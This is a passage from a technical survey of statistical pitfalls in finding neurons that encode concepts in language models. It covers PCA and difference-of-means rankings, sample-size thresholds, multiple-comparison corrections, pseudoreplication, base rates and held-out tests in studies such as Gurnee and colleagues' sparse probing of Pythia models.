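In this small example, finding the right neuron, neuron 2, takes both well-matched pairs and normalised differences. Pairing the inputs in order and flipping the signs at random gives loadings of about 1.00, 0.01 and −0.02. Neuron 1 ranks first because its differences (−1, −5, 17, −10 and 14) are larger than the other neurons'. If the inputs in each pair matched in whatever drives neuron 1, its differences would be zero, and neuron 3 would rank first because of its one difference of 10. Also scaling each difference to length 1, so that no pair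 counts for more than another, puts neuron 2 first, with a loading of almost 1.

Zou and colleagues often pair inputs at random, without labels, and report that this frequently works well enough. Random pairing by itself does little to single out the concept, because the difference between the activations for two independent inputs has exactly twice the covariance of the activations for one. Apart from the effects of normalisation and sampling error, the first component is therefore the same as for the original activations. The template directs the analysis towards the concept by mentioning it and ending just where the model would have to assess it. Labels are still needed afterwards, because the component's sign is arbitrary and someone has to decide which end means "truthful". In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

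They then multiply the whole reading vector by the activations of a new input, without ranking its coordinates by their loadings. Those coordinates are also dimensions of the model's hidden states, not MLP neurons. Turning such a vector into a list of neurons is a further step that assumes the large loadings matter and the small ones can be ignored.

### Keeping 16 of 128 loadings in NeuroSAT

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on NeuroSAT, a network trained on a logic problem. The input is a list of clauses, such as "x or not-y or z", and the task is to find truth values for the variables that make every clause true. NeuroSAT keeps a vector of 128 numbers for each clause and each *literal* (a variable or its negation), and repeatedly updates these vectors by passing messages between clauses and literals.

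Shoham and colleagues ran the network for 500 rounds on thousands of problems. They computed a covariance matrix for every round of every problem, averaged these matrices over each of three collections of problems, and took the leading eigenvectors, separately for literals and clauses. The first component accounted for about 90 percent of the variance and the second for about 8 percent. They used labels only afterwards, when they compared the components with quantities from well-known algorithms. For literals, the sign of the first component gave the truth value, and a variable and its negation usually fell on opposite sides of zero. The component's size reflected how many clauses depended on that literal alone to be true.

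The measurements were then repeated with all but the 16 largest loadings of each component set to zero. The three collections contained problems with few clauses per variable, problems with many clauses per variable, and "planted" problems built around a known solution.

| Measurement | Component | Few clauses | Many clauses | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables with the same truth value as their negation | Full | 7.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
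| | 16 loadings | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Clauses with a single true literal that the component places correctly | Full | 61% | 89% | 97% |
| | 16 loadings | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Distance from a majority vote after the first round | Full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 16 loadings | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The first two measurements hardly change when the component is shortened. The third, which concerns the network's starting point, changes more. After one round, the full component reproduces a simple rule that makes each variable true if it appears more often plain than negated. The shortened component differs from it on between one in seven and one in five variables, if the distances are shares of the variables, as the paper's other distances are. The paper describes the results with the shortened components as almost identical overall, which fits the first two measurements better than the third.

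NeuroSAT is a favourable case for this method. Nearly everything in its vectors serves one task, so the main direction of variation had a good chance of being the main concept. The 16 coordinates are enough to read off most of what the component encodes, but they may not be the only such set. With 90 percent of the variance along a single direction, many coordinates must rise and fall together, so other sets of 16 might have done nearly as well.

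## What mathematical analysis says about these rankings

In NeuroSAT, the direction of largest variation matched the truth values the network was computing. A short calculation shows when to expect this match. Similar calculations show how many inputs a ranking needs, how many neurons make the list of top neurons by chance, and what that list can leave out.

### When the first component follows the concept

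Let p be the share of positive inputs, μ⁺ and μ⁻ the average activations on the positive and negative sets, and δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ the difference of means, now a vector with one entry per neuron. The overall average is pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻. The positive average therefore lies (1 − p)δ away from it, and the negative average lies −pδ away. Each input's deviation from the overall average is one of these two shifts plus the input's deviation from the average of its own set. Deviations within a set average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the covariance matrix splits in two:

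C = W + [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] δδᵀ = W + p(1 − p) δδᵀ

W is the within-class covariance, which averages the covariance matrices of the two sets in proportion to their sizes. The outer product δδᵀ is a table whose entry for neurons j and k is δ_j times δ_k. Along a direction v of length 1, the variance is

vᵀCv = vᵀWv + p(1 − p)(v·δ)²

The first component maximises this sum, and only the second term relates to the concept. If the neurons vary equally and independently within each set, the first term is the same in every direction, so the first component points along δ. Given enough data, principal component analysis and the difference of means then rank the neurons identically.

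It takes only two neurons to break the match. Suppose neuron 1 has a within-class variance of 9 and ignores the concept, while neuron 2 has a within-class variance of 1 and rises by 2 when the concept is present, so δ = (0, 2). With balanced sets, p(1 − p) is ¼ and the concept adds ¼ × 4 = 1 to neuron 2's variance:

C = diag(9, 1) + diag(0, 1) = diag(9, 2)

The first component is neuron 1, whose AUROC is 0.5. Neuron 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 if its activations are normally distributed, but its activation would have to rise by more than 5.7 on positive examples for it to become the first component. The required rise is larger in unbalanced sets. With 10 percent positives, p(1 − p) falls to 0.09 and the required rise grows to 9.4.

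Rescaling the two neurons to equal variance does not make the method work, because they are uncorrelated. The rescaled covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every direction has the same variance and none ranks first. Rescaling helps when many neurons carry the concept, because they are then correlated. For example, ten neurons that each have a standardised difference of 2, and are otherwise independent, have pairwise correlations of 0.5 in a balanced set. After rescaling, the direction that weights them equally has a variance of 5.5, compared with 1 for a neuron that varies independently.

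### What pairing removes and what centring deletes

Pairing works on W. Suppose the two inputs of pair i share a context, such as the topic and length of a sentence, that contributes c_i to both sets of activations, and each input also has private noise e_i:

a_i⁺ = c_i + δ + e_i⁺

a_i⁻ = c_i + e_i⁻

a_i⁺ − a_i⁻ = δ + e_i⁺ − e_i⁻

The subtraction cancels the context, however much it varies from pair to pair, and turns the concept into a constant, δ, which centring then removes. If E is the covariance of the private noise, the covariance of the differences is therefore 2E, which doesn't depend on δ.

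With the random signs b_i that Beaglehole and colleagues use, centring removes little, and because b_i² = 1 the covariance is approximately

δδᵀ + 2E

In the two-neuron example, suppose that 7 of neuron 1's 9 units of variance come from the shared context and the other 2 are private, while neuron 2's single unit is all private.

| Data given to the analysis | Variance of neuron 1 | Variance of neuron 2 | First component |
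|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs pooled | 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Neuron 1 |
| Paired differences, centred | 4 | 2 | Neuron 1 |
| Paired differences with random signs | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Neuron 2 |

In the middle row, principal component analysis favours the neuron that responds least consistently across pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the extreme case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The differences then have no variance, so the first component is undefined even though the concept is very clear. The difference of means still recovers the vector exactly.

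Random signs are an imperfect fix when there are few pairs, because centring still removes a share of δδᵀ equal to the square of the average sign. For k pairs, that share is 1/k on average. With 128 pairs the loss is under 1 percent. With five, the smallest number that Zou and colleagues usually use, it averages 20 percent, and one time in 16 all five signs agree and the constant shift disappears entirely. Alternating the signs avoids the problem when the number of pairs is even. The "Center PCA" option in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing the behaviour of language models, also avoids it. This option subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, so half of every difference enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the average is exactly zero. The framework's "Diff PCA" option uses the positive-minus-negative differences unchanged, so it loses the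 constant shift if the software centres them.

### How many inputs the first component needs

The calculations so far assume the covariance matrix is known exactly. In practice, a researcher estimates it from perhaps a few hundred inputs, though a layer may have thousands of neurons. Statisticians study this situation with the *spiked covariance model*, in which the data vary equally in all directions except one, where a signal adds extra variance.

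Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, writes each input as x = uv + σξ. Here v is a fixed direction, u is a random quantity with average 0 and variance 1, σ is the noise level and ξ is independent noise in every coordinate. The quantity u can be a class label of +1 or −1, in which case v is half the difference of means. Write s = ‖δ‖²/(4σ²) for the strength of the signal relative to the noise, where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of δ. For n inputs and N neurons, both large, Nadler's result for the squared cosine between the estimated first component and the true direction becomes

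cos² = (ns²/N − 1) / (ns²/N + s) if ns²/N is above 1, and 0 otherwise

A squared cosine of 1 means that the estimate is perfect, and 0 means that it has nothing to do with the concept.

For the difference of means, the calculation is simpler. With n/2 inputs in each set, every entry of the estimated δ has an error variance of 4σ²/n, so the errors of all N entries add up to 4Nσ²/n and

cos² = ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 4Nσ²/n)

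This agrees with the fully labelled case in Lelarge and Miolane's *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019). They also prove that, in this model, no method classifies new inputs better than one that uses the average of the labelled data.

For a layer of 6,144 neurons with unit noise and a squared mean difference of 32, s = 8. With 200 balanced inputs, ns²/N is 2.08. The squared cosine is then (2.08 − 1)/(2.08 + 8) = 0.11 for the first component and 32/(32 + 123) = 0.21 for the difference of means. The table adds other sample sizes and principal component analysis on paired differences with random signs. The first-component formula also applies to the paired differences, with half as many observations, twice the noise variance and four times the signal variance. These figures assume that the pairs share no context that subtraction would remove.

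| Inputs | First component, pooled inputs | First component, sign-flipped pairs | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Labels help most when there are few inputs. Pairing the inputs recovers part of the advantage of having labels, because knowing that each pair contains one positive and one negative input gives partial information about the labels. With thousands of inputs, the three methods produce nearly the same rankings.

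Below the threshold, the first component points in a random direction, even if the concept separates the two sets almost perfectly. With 200 inputs, ns²/N reaches 1 at a squared mean difference of about 22. Just below that value, the two sets would lie 4.7 standard deviations apart along the true direction, with an AUROC of 0.9995. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, calls this sudden change the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Its example has 500 variables and 1,000 samples, for which the signal must add at least 0.71 to a noise variance of 1, and it simulates one signal above that value (1.5) and one below it (0.5). *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) notes that the failure occurs even when the data are perfectly Gaussian. Nadler shows that there is no exact threshold with finite numbers of inputs and variables,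 but the first component can still switch abruptly from the signal to noise when the largest noise direction has more variance than the signal.

The failure is hard to notice from the component itself. For 200 inputs measured across 6,144 neurons, pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction gives a first component with a variance of about 43, because the analysis searches so many directions for the largest value. A squared mean difference of 32 raises this only to about 44.

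Other methods also face the limit that applies to principal component analysis. Lelarge and Miolane computed the lowest error that any method could achieve with and without labels. In the case they plot, with as many inputs as dimensions, no method can learn from unlabelled inputs alone until the noise drops below the same threshold. Above that threshold, adding unlabelled inputs to a few labelled ones barely helps.

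A poorly estimated direction can still classify new inputs well. In the example with 200 inputs, noise makes up 89 percent of the squared weights in the first component and 79 percent in the difference of means. Projecting new inputs onto these directions still gives AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97, respectively, because the noise is spread over thousands of neurons and largely averages out. Good predictions from the whole vector are therefore weak evidence that its largest entries belong to the right neurons.

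Whether the neurons that carry a concept reach the top of the list depends on how widely the concept is spread. If 32 neurons each shift by one standard deviation, their loadings on the first component average 0.058, while noise gives every loading a standard deviation of 0.012, so most of the 32 would reach the top. If the same sum of squared shifts is spread equally over all 6,144 neurons, each shifts by 0.07 standard deviations and the order of the list is close to random. Nadler draws a related conclusion, that selecting variables before the analysis can help when the signal is known to involve only a few of them.

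Real activations do not have equal, independent noise. Correlations between neurons can concentrate the noise in fewer directions, which makes the other directions easier to estimate. But they also create strong directions unrelated to the concept, which compete with it to be the first component, as neuron 1 did. The exact figures will therefore not apply to a language model. The dependence on the ratio of inputs to neurons is still a reason to distrust a component computed from a handful of prompts unless it predicts the concept in new inputs.

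### False hits in a search through many neurons

Scoring neurons one at a time avoids these problems with directions, but some neurons will score high by chance. A model with 24 layers of 6,144 neurons has 147,456 neurons to test. The *p-value* of a score is the probability of getting a score at least as extreme if the neuron had no relation to the labels. If a researcher accepts every neuron with a p-value below 0.001, about 147 would pass by chance even if none were related to the labels. Correlations between neurons do not change this expected number.

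In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using standard analyses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with principal components. It finds nominally significant correlations between components and the sentiment of film reviews in an untrained, randomly initialised BERT.

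The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 147,456 tests, a neuron would count as a hit only if its p-value were below 0.00000034, which keeps the chance of any false hit below 5 percent. That is stricter than most searches need, because a list with a few wrong neurons can still be useful.

*False discovery rate control* instead limits the expected share of false hits on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual method, has three steps:

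1. Sort the p-values of all M neurons from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the tolerable share of false hits, q, such as 0.05.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/M, and accept the first k neurons.

If no neuron had any relation to the labels, a p-value cut-off of t would let through about Mt of them, so the third step selects the longest list for which Mt is at most a fraction q of the list's length. Suppose 1,000 neurons have p-values below 0.001. About 147 of them, or 15 percent, could be false hits. To accept 1,000 neurons at q = 0.05, the thousandth-smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.00034, which allows for only about 50 false hits. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.

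Researchers have begun to apply this kind of control to neural networks. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, adapt it to searches for patterns in a model's behavior, where the number of hypotheses is not fixed in advance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that reproduce their correlations but have no connection of their own with the label. A feature is accepted as real only if its link to the label is clearly stronger than its copy's.

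*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) tests a different hypothesis, that no neuron responds preferentially to any concept and no concept preferentially activates any neuron. It compares a neuron's score for a concept with other neurons' scores for that concept and with the neuron's scores for other concepts, then applies a Bonferroni correction to the smaller of the two p-values. This suits a search for rare specialised neurons, but if half a layer carried the concept equally well, no neuron would stand out.

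None of these corrections fixes badly chosen inputs. If the word "for" appears only in the positive prompts, a neuron that responds only to that word will pass any significance test.

### Nulls from shuffled labels

The formulas for p-values assume things about the activations, such as bell-shaped distributions, that often fail for neurons that are usually silent. Shuffling the labels avoids these assumptions. The researcher assigns the labels to the inputs at random, repeats the scoring, and does this B times. The p-value is

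(1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 shuffles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test is valid for any B, so 20 shuffles are enough to reach 0.05. But testing each of 147,456 neurons separately at the Bonferroni limit would take about three million shuffles. Recording only the highest score among all neurons in each shuffle requires far fewer. The probability that any neuron's real score exceeds all of 99 such maxima by chance is at most 1 percent. Shuffling changes only the labels, so it preserves the correlations between neurons.

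The shuffled runs must repeat every choice made in the real analysis, or more neurons will pass by chance than the threshold allows. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a search for mouse neurons that respond to position, speed and other aspects of behaviour. Neural signals can lag behind behaviour, so they tried 17 or 25 delays for each pair of neuron and behaviour and kept the best, but their null distribution did not repeat this choice. They ran the full search on recordings in which they had destroyed the alignment between brain and behaviour. The nominal threshold should have passed 1 pair in every 1,000, but it passed 1.4 with the delay fixed at zero and 5.1 with the search for the best delay. In a language model, picking the best token position or the best of several ways to pool activations creates the same kind of excess if the shuffled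 runs don't repeat the choice.

Pospelov and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, because under a strict correction the same neuron would be accepted in a small recording and rejected in a large one. Instead, they added a requirement that each pair carry at least 0.04 bits of information above chance. This lowered the measured rate of false hits to 0.45 per 1,000 pairs, which implies that about 2 percent of the 9,598 pairs they accepted were false. Combining a minimum effect size with a measured error rate is a reasonable alternative to a correction, provided that the error rate is measured by actually running the search on data with no signal.

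### Inflated scores and circular analysis

Selection also exaggerates the scores of neurons that do carry the concept. If a neuron with a true standardised difference of 0.3 is tested on 100 positive and 100 negative inputs, its measured difference varies around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The measured difference must be at least 0.47 to give a p-value below 0.001. Only 12 percent of such neurons reach that threshold, and their average measured difference is 0.53, nearly twice the true value. Each will probably score lower on new inputs, even though none is a false positive.

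Small samples make this worse, since only very large measurements can pass. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated correlations between unrelated variables. The false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. A high score from a few prompts can therefore come from luck as well as from a strong effect.

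*Circular analysis* means using the same data to select something and then to test it. Makin and Orban de Xivry give an example in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons, but researchers split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the two groups responded differently. Neurons that measured low partly by chance will tend to measure higher the second time, and those that measured high partly by chance will tend to measure lower, even if the manipulation does nothing. The equivalent in a search for concept neurons is to pick the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means and then report, from the same inputs, that they distinguish the sets with high significance.

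The circularity can be less obvious when a researcher looks at the data before deciding where to test. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem in brain recordings in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*. Researchers often place the time window of their analysis around landmarks they have seen in the results. The paper treats this as a form of the multiple-comparisons problem, because the researcher has in effect tested every window that could have looked promising. Choosing a layer by its score has the same effect, and the remedy is again to test on inputs that were not used to make any choice.

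### Tokens from one text are not independent

All of these tests depend on the number of independent observations, which counting tokens can easily overstate. Tokens from the same text share a topic, author and style, so a neuron's activations on them tend to be similar. Treating dependent observations as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent.

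Makin and Orban de Xivry show how counting repeated measurements as independent observations lowers the correlation needed for significance. With ten participants, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If researchers measure each participant twice and count 20 observations, 0.44 seems to be enough.

For language models, the distortion can be much larger. Suppose every token in a text has the same label, such as "French", each text supplies m tokens, and two activations from the same text have a correlation of r. The variance of the average activation is then larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

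1 + (m − 1)r

The previous section mentioned a neuron with a standardised difference of only 0.1 but a t statistic of 7, because each set had 10,000 inputs. If those inputs are 500 tokens from each of 20 texts, and r is 0.1, the factor is about 51. Each set then carries about as much information as 200 independent tokens, and the correct t statistic is about 1, which is too small to be good evidence of a difference.

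Averaging the activations within each text before testing solves the problem, though it reduces the sample to its true size, the number of texts. When shuffling labels, the researcher has to keep the same label for all tokens from a text. Held-out data should come from new texts, since tokens from the same text share incidental features. Prompts generated from a few templates should be grouped by template in the same way.

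Brain recordings need a similar precaution. The fluorescent signal that Pospelov and colleagues measured fades over one to two seconds, and an animal's behaviour also changes gradually. Shuffling individual moments would destroy this continuity and make chance associations look rarer than they are. They therefore shift the whole behaviour record by a random amount relative to the neural recording, moving whatever runs past the end to the beginning. This breaks the alignment between the two signals but keeps both smooth.

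### Rare concepts and weak neurons

Even a score measured without error can mislead about ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on 95 percent of positive inputs and 1 percent of negative ones. In a balanced test, 99 percent of its firings are correct, and its AUROC is 0.97. Now suppose the concept occurs once in every 1,000 tokens. In a million tokens, the neuron fires on 950 of the 1,000 that have the concept and on 9,990 of the 999,000 that do not. Its precision is

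950 / (950 + 9,990) = 0.087

so more than nine in ten of its firings have nothing to do with the concept. This is the same arithmetic that reconciled the high AUROCs of the phrase neurons found by Shabalin and Piotrowski with the unrelated texts that activated those neurons most.

For half of its firings to be correct, the neuron could fire on at most 0.095 percent of negatives. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,000 independent negatives, even if the neuron fired on none of them, because zero firings on n negatives shows with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. With a few hundred negatives, one cannot distinguish a neuron specific to a rare concept from one that mostly responds to other things.

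A layer can represent a concept strongly even when each neuron on the list is weak. Suppose 100 neurons have independent, bell-shaped noise, and each has a standardised difference of 0.3, which gives an AUROC of only 0.58. When their activations are added together, the shifts total 100 × 0.3 = 30, but the noise grows only by the square root of 100, to 10. The sum has a standardised difference of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98.

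A ranked list would recover little of this. If the 100 neurons are in a layer of 6,144 and the researcher has 200 inputs, about 12 of the 100 reach a p-value below 0.001, along with about six neurons unrelated to the concept. On new inputs, the sum of the 12 genuine neurons has an AUROC of 0.77, and including the six others lowers it to 0.73. The first principal component does worse because the squared mean difference is 100 × 0.09 = 9, far below the roughly 22 required for it to detect the concept with this many inputs. More data would bring all 100 neurons below the p-value threshold, but a list cut at ten would still reach an AUROC of only 0.75.

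The gain from summing neurons depends on how independent their noise is. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 10 to 33, and the sum's AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.74. No other weighting of these 100 neurons would do better, because the shared noise moves them all in the same direction as the concept does. Scores computed one neuron at a time are the same with or without this correlation, so they cannot show how clearly 100 weak neurons together represent the concept.

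## Tests of selected neurons on new inputs

In a held-out test, researchers choose neurons using one set of labelled inputs and measure how well those neurons identify the concept in another. If both sets come from the same collection, the test shows whether a high score was luck, but both sets share any flaw in the collection, such as a word that appears only in the positive prompts. Ordinary text, or images from a different source, can expose the flaw because they contain things the researchers did not plan for.

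The most detailed of these tests date from 2021 to 2023. Their largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with more than one classifier, to separate the quality of the ranking from the ability of the classifier. Their data were words in nine languages, labelled for 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. They recorded the 768 output units in each of layers 2, 7 and 12 of two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. These are units in the broad sense, not MLP neurons. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model.

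They compared three rankings:

- *Probeless* adds up the differences between class averages, as described earlier.
- *Linear* trains a linear probe on all 768 units and ranks them by the average size of their weights.
- *Gaussian* assumes that activations are bell-shaped. It picks the unit that best predicts the attribute, then the unit that adds most to the first, and so on.

They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, which made seven orderings. They trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top units from each ordering.

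The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of units. With ten units, the Gaussian classifier was significantly more accurate than the linear one under six of the seven orderings. Part of its advantage came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov detected this with John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *control task*, which gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model would not be expected to encode these random labels, so a classifier that predicts them well must be memorising which word has which label. A classifier's selectivity, which is different from a neuron's selectivity, is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Beyond a certain number of units, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one under every ordering.

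Memorising helps most with parts of speech, because a few very common words, such as pronouns and determiners, supply many of the examples. The Gaussian classifier usually did better on parts of speech, even with a random or reversed ordering. It did worse on attributes where few of the informative units had bell-shaped activations, and was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

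The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few units, but worse when it used many. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method finds a few good units but then misses informative ones whose activations are not normally distributed. The Probeless ranking was decent but usually worse than the other two.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies control tasks to probes of whole layers and tracks the scores through training. For two of its tasks, the control probe outperformed the real one, because the control labels depend only on the word, and a word's identity is easy to read from the residual stream. For tasks about short word sequences, the training and test sets contained different sequences, and the control probe did worse on the test set than always guessing the average. Holding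 out whole words or phrases, not just new occurrences of them, is therefore a simple way to guard against memorising.

### Encoded information and used information

Even a fair classification test shows only that the units encode the attribute. To find which units the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top units of each ranking and checked which word the model then predicted. A change counted as a success if it altered only the attribute. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" was a success, but "prepared" was not.

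They first tried *ablation*, which here means setting units to zero. It achieved little. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the predictions. When errors did appear, the new words were mostly common ones such as "and", or punctuation. Shifting the units from the average for one value of the attribute towards the average for another worked much better:

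h_j → h_j + α_j [q_j(z′) − q_j(z)]

Here h_j is the activation of unit j, z is the word's current value (such as present tense), z′ is the desired value (such as past tense), and q_j gives the unit's average activation for each value. The factor α_j is 8 for the top-ranked unit and smaller for lower-ranked units. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless units changed 37 percent of the words as intended, whereas zeroing the same units changed none.

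The success rate rises with the number of shifted units and then levels off. Averaging the published results over eight pairs of language and attribute and three layers gives the following figures for that point:

| Ranking | Success, multilingual BERT | Units shifted | Success, XLM-R | Units shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 25% | 59 | 20% | 51 |
| Linear | 21% | 93 | 20% | 79 |
| Gaussian | 16% | 91 | 9% | 90 |

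Probeless, usually the weakest ranking in the classification tests, does best here, and Gaussian does worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that Probeless tends to select units the model uses.

However, the comparison favours Probeless, which ranks units by the difference between their class averages. The shift applied to each unit is proportional to that difference, so shifting 50 Probeless units moves the activations further than shifting 50 units from another list. This may also be why Probeless caused more unintended errors. The Linear ranking may benefit too, because its top units overlap more with those of Probeless than the Gaussian ranking's do. A fairer test would use the same total shift for every list. Other evidence supports the general distinction between encoded and used information,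 including the study of counting in image models described in the first section.

### Sparse probes in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP neurons and tested many more kinds of concept. They used seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. Their more than 100 concepts include human and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For each concept, they trained sparse probes, which use at most k neurons.

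In their comparison of selection methods, described earlier, the advantage of choosing neurons by difference of means rather than at random fell by about half when the group grew from one neuron to eight. A good score from a larger group is therefore weaker evidence that those particular neurons matter.

Some concepts had no short list of neurons. A probe for false statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 percent accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, but they suspect the probe instead picked up signs of confusion at an unexpected ending.

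When one neuron identifies a concept poorly but several do it well, superposition is only one possible reason. The concept may be a union of narrower ones, as when a model represents "athlete" with separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. Checking whether only one of the neurons fires for each athlete would distinguish this from superposition. The concept may also be an intersection. A neuron for living female footballers would add little if the model already has neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer". The same check would not distinguish this case from superposition, because all three neurons should fire together.

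Model size also affects the results. Single neurons for programming languages and facts about people tended to appear only in larger models, while results for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can also split a concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. The best single-neuron score would then fall even though the larger model represents capital letters in more detail.

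### The same neurons in ordinary text

Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the activations of some of their best neurons on large samples of ordinary text and found that high held-out scores were often misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score much, for the base-rate reasons explained in the previous section. The neuron seems to respond to titles of any kind.

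Neurons chosen because they responded to the names of particular kinds of athletes had a similar problem. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport, including its players. The "hockey" neuron appeared to respond to Canada. All of these neurons had passed a test on new names, but it contained only names. Wilam guards against this problem by also measuring each neuron on ordinary code.

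The compound words gave the clearest case of polysemantic neurons. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", many neurons distinguished the compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. In ordinary text, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases, some of which activated them more strongly than the compound did. But adding the activations of three neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

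The sum works because the unrelated phrases that activate each neuron are different. Suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 5 on "social security" and 8 on an unrelated phrase that doesn't activate the other two. A threshold on any one neuron can't isolate "social security", because 8 is greater than 5. But the sum is 15 for "social security" and 8 for each of the other phrases. A ranked list is therefore useful here only if one reads its neurons together.

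A concept could produce a similar pattern merely because its direction doesn't align with individual neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best single neurons in each early layer with the 50 best directions after randomly mixing the whole layer. The neurons predicted the compounds better, so individual neurons seem to matter. The case for superposition also requires that there be more features than neurons, which they infer from the enormous number of phrases and names a model can recognise.

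Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly would have hidden the mixture. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of one such neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples might have thought the neuron was specific to German.

The evidence was stronger for neurons that respond to the context of a passage. The researchers selected these neurons by their average activation over a passage, then recorded their activation on every token and found neurons that were active on nearly all tokens in one context and few outside it. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. However, the French neuron also fired on French names in text in other languages, and many code neurons were inactive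 in comments. The French passages all came from the European Parliament, so the probe might have learned a style or topic instead of the language, although the passages in other languages came from the same source. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons probably have a single meaning, but ruling out rare exceptions would require searching billions of tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the models use these neurons. They set one neuron to zero on every token and measured the *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less accurately. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8 percent on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. In both models, the loss on other contexts barely changed. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which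 has about 43 times as many neurons. A small effect in a large model therefore does not mean that the researchers chose the wrong neuron, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

Removing single neurons had little effect on how well the models classified people by gender, occupation, or whether they were alive. The models may have computed these facts in an earlier layer, or other neurons may duplicate the information. The held-out scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

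### Agreement between ranking methods

An alternative to classification scores is to check which neurons different methods agree on. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six rankings in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, again using the 768 output units of each layer. It also gives another reason to distrust classification scores, because random units can score so close to the maximum that accuracy barely distinguishes good lists from bad ones. A classifier identified parts of speech with 92 percent accuracy from 100 random BERT units, compared with 96 percent from the top 100 Probeless units.

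Four of the rankings come from probes. *Lasso* uses the L1 penalty described earlier. *Ridge* penalises the squares of the weights, which spreads the weight over correlated units. *Elastic net* combines both penalties. The fourth is the Gaussian method that Antverg and Belinkov tested. The other two rankings are Probeless and *intersection over union*, which counts the words for which a unit exceeds a threshold and the concept is present, then divides by the number of words for which at least one of these is true.

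Fan and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the rankings share over 60 percent of their top neurons. This is true only of some pairs. For parts of speech in BERT, with lists of 10 to 50 units, they report the following overlaps:

| Pair of rankings | Largest overlap reported |
|---|---|
| Probeless and elastic net | 66% |
| Elastic net and lasso | 64% |
| Probeless and lasso | 55% |
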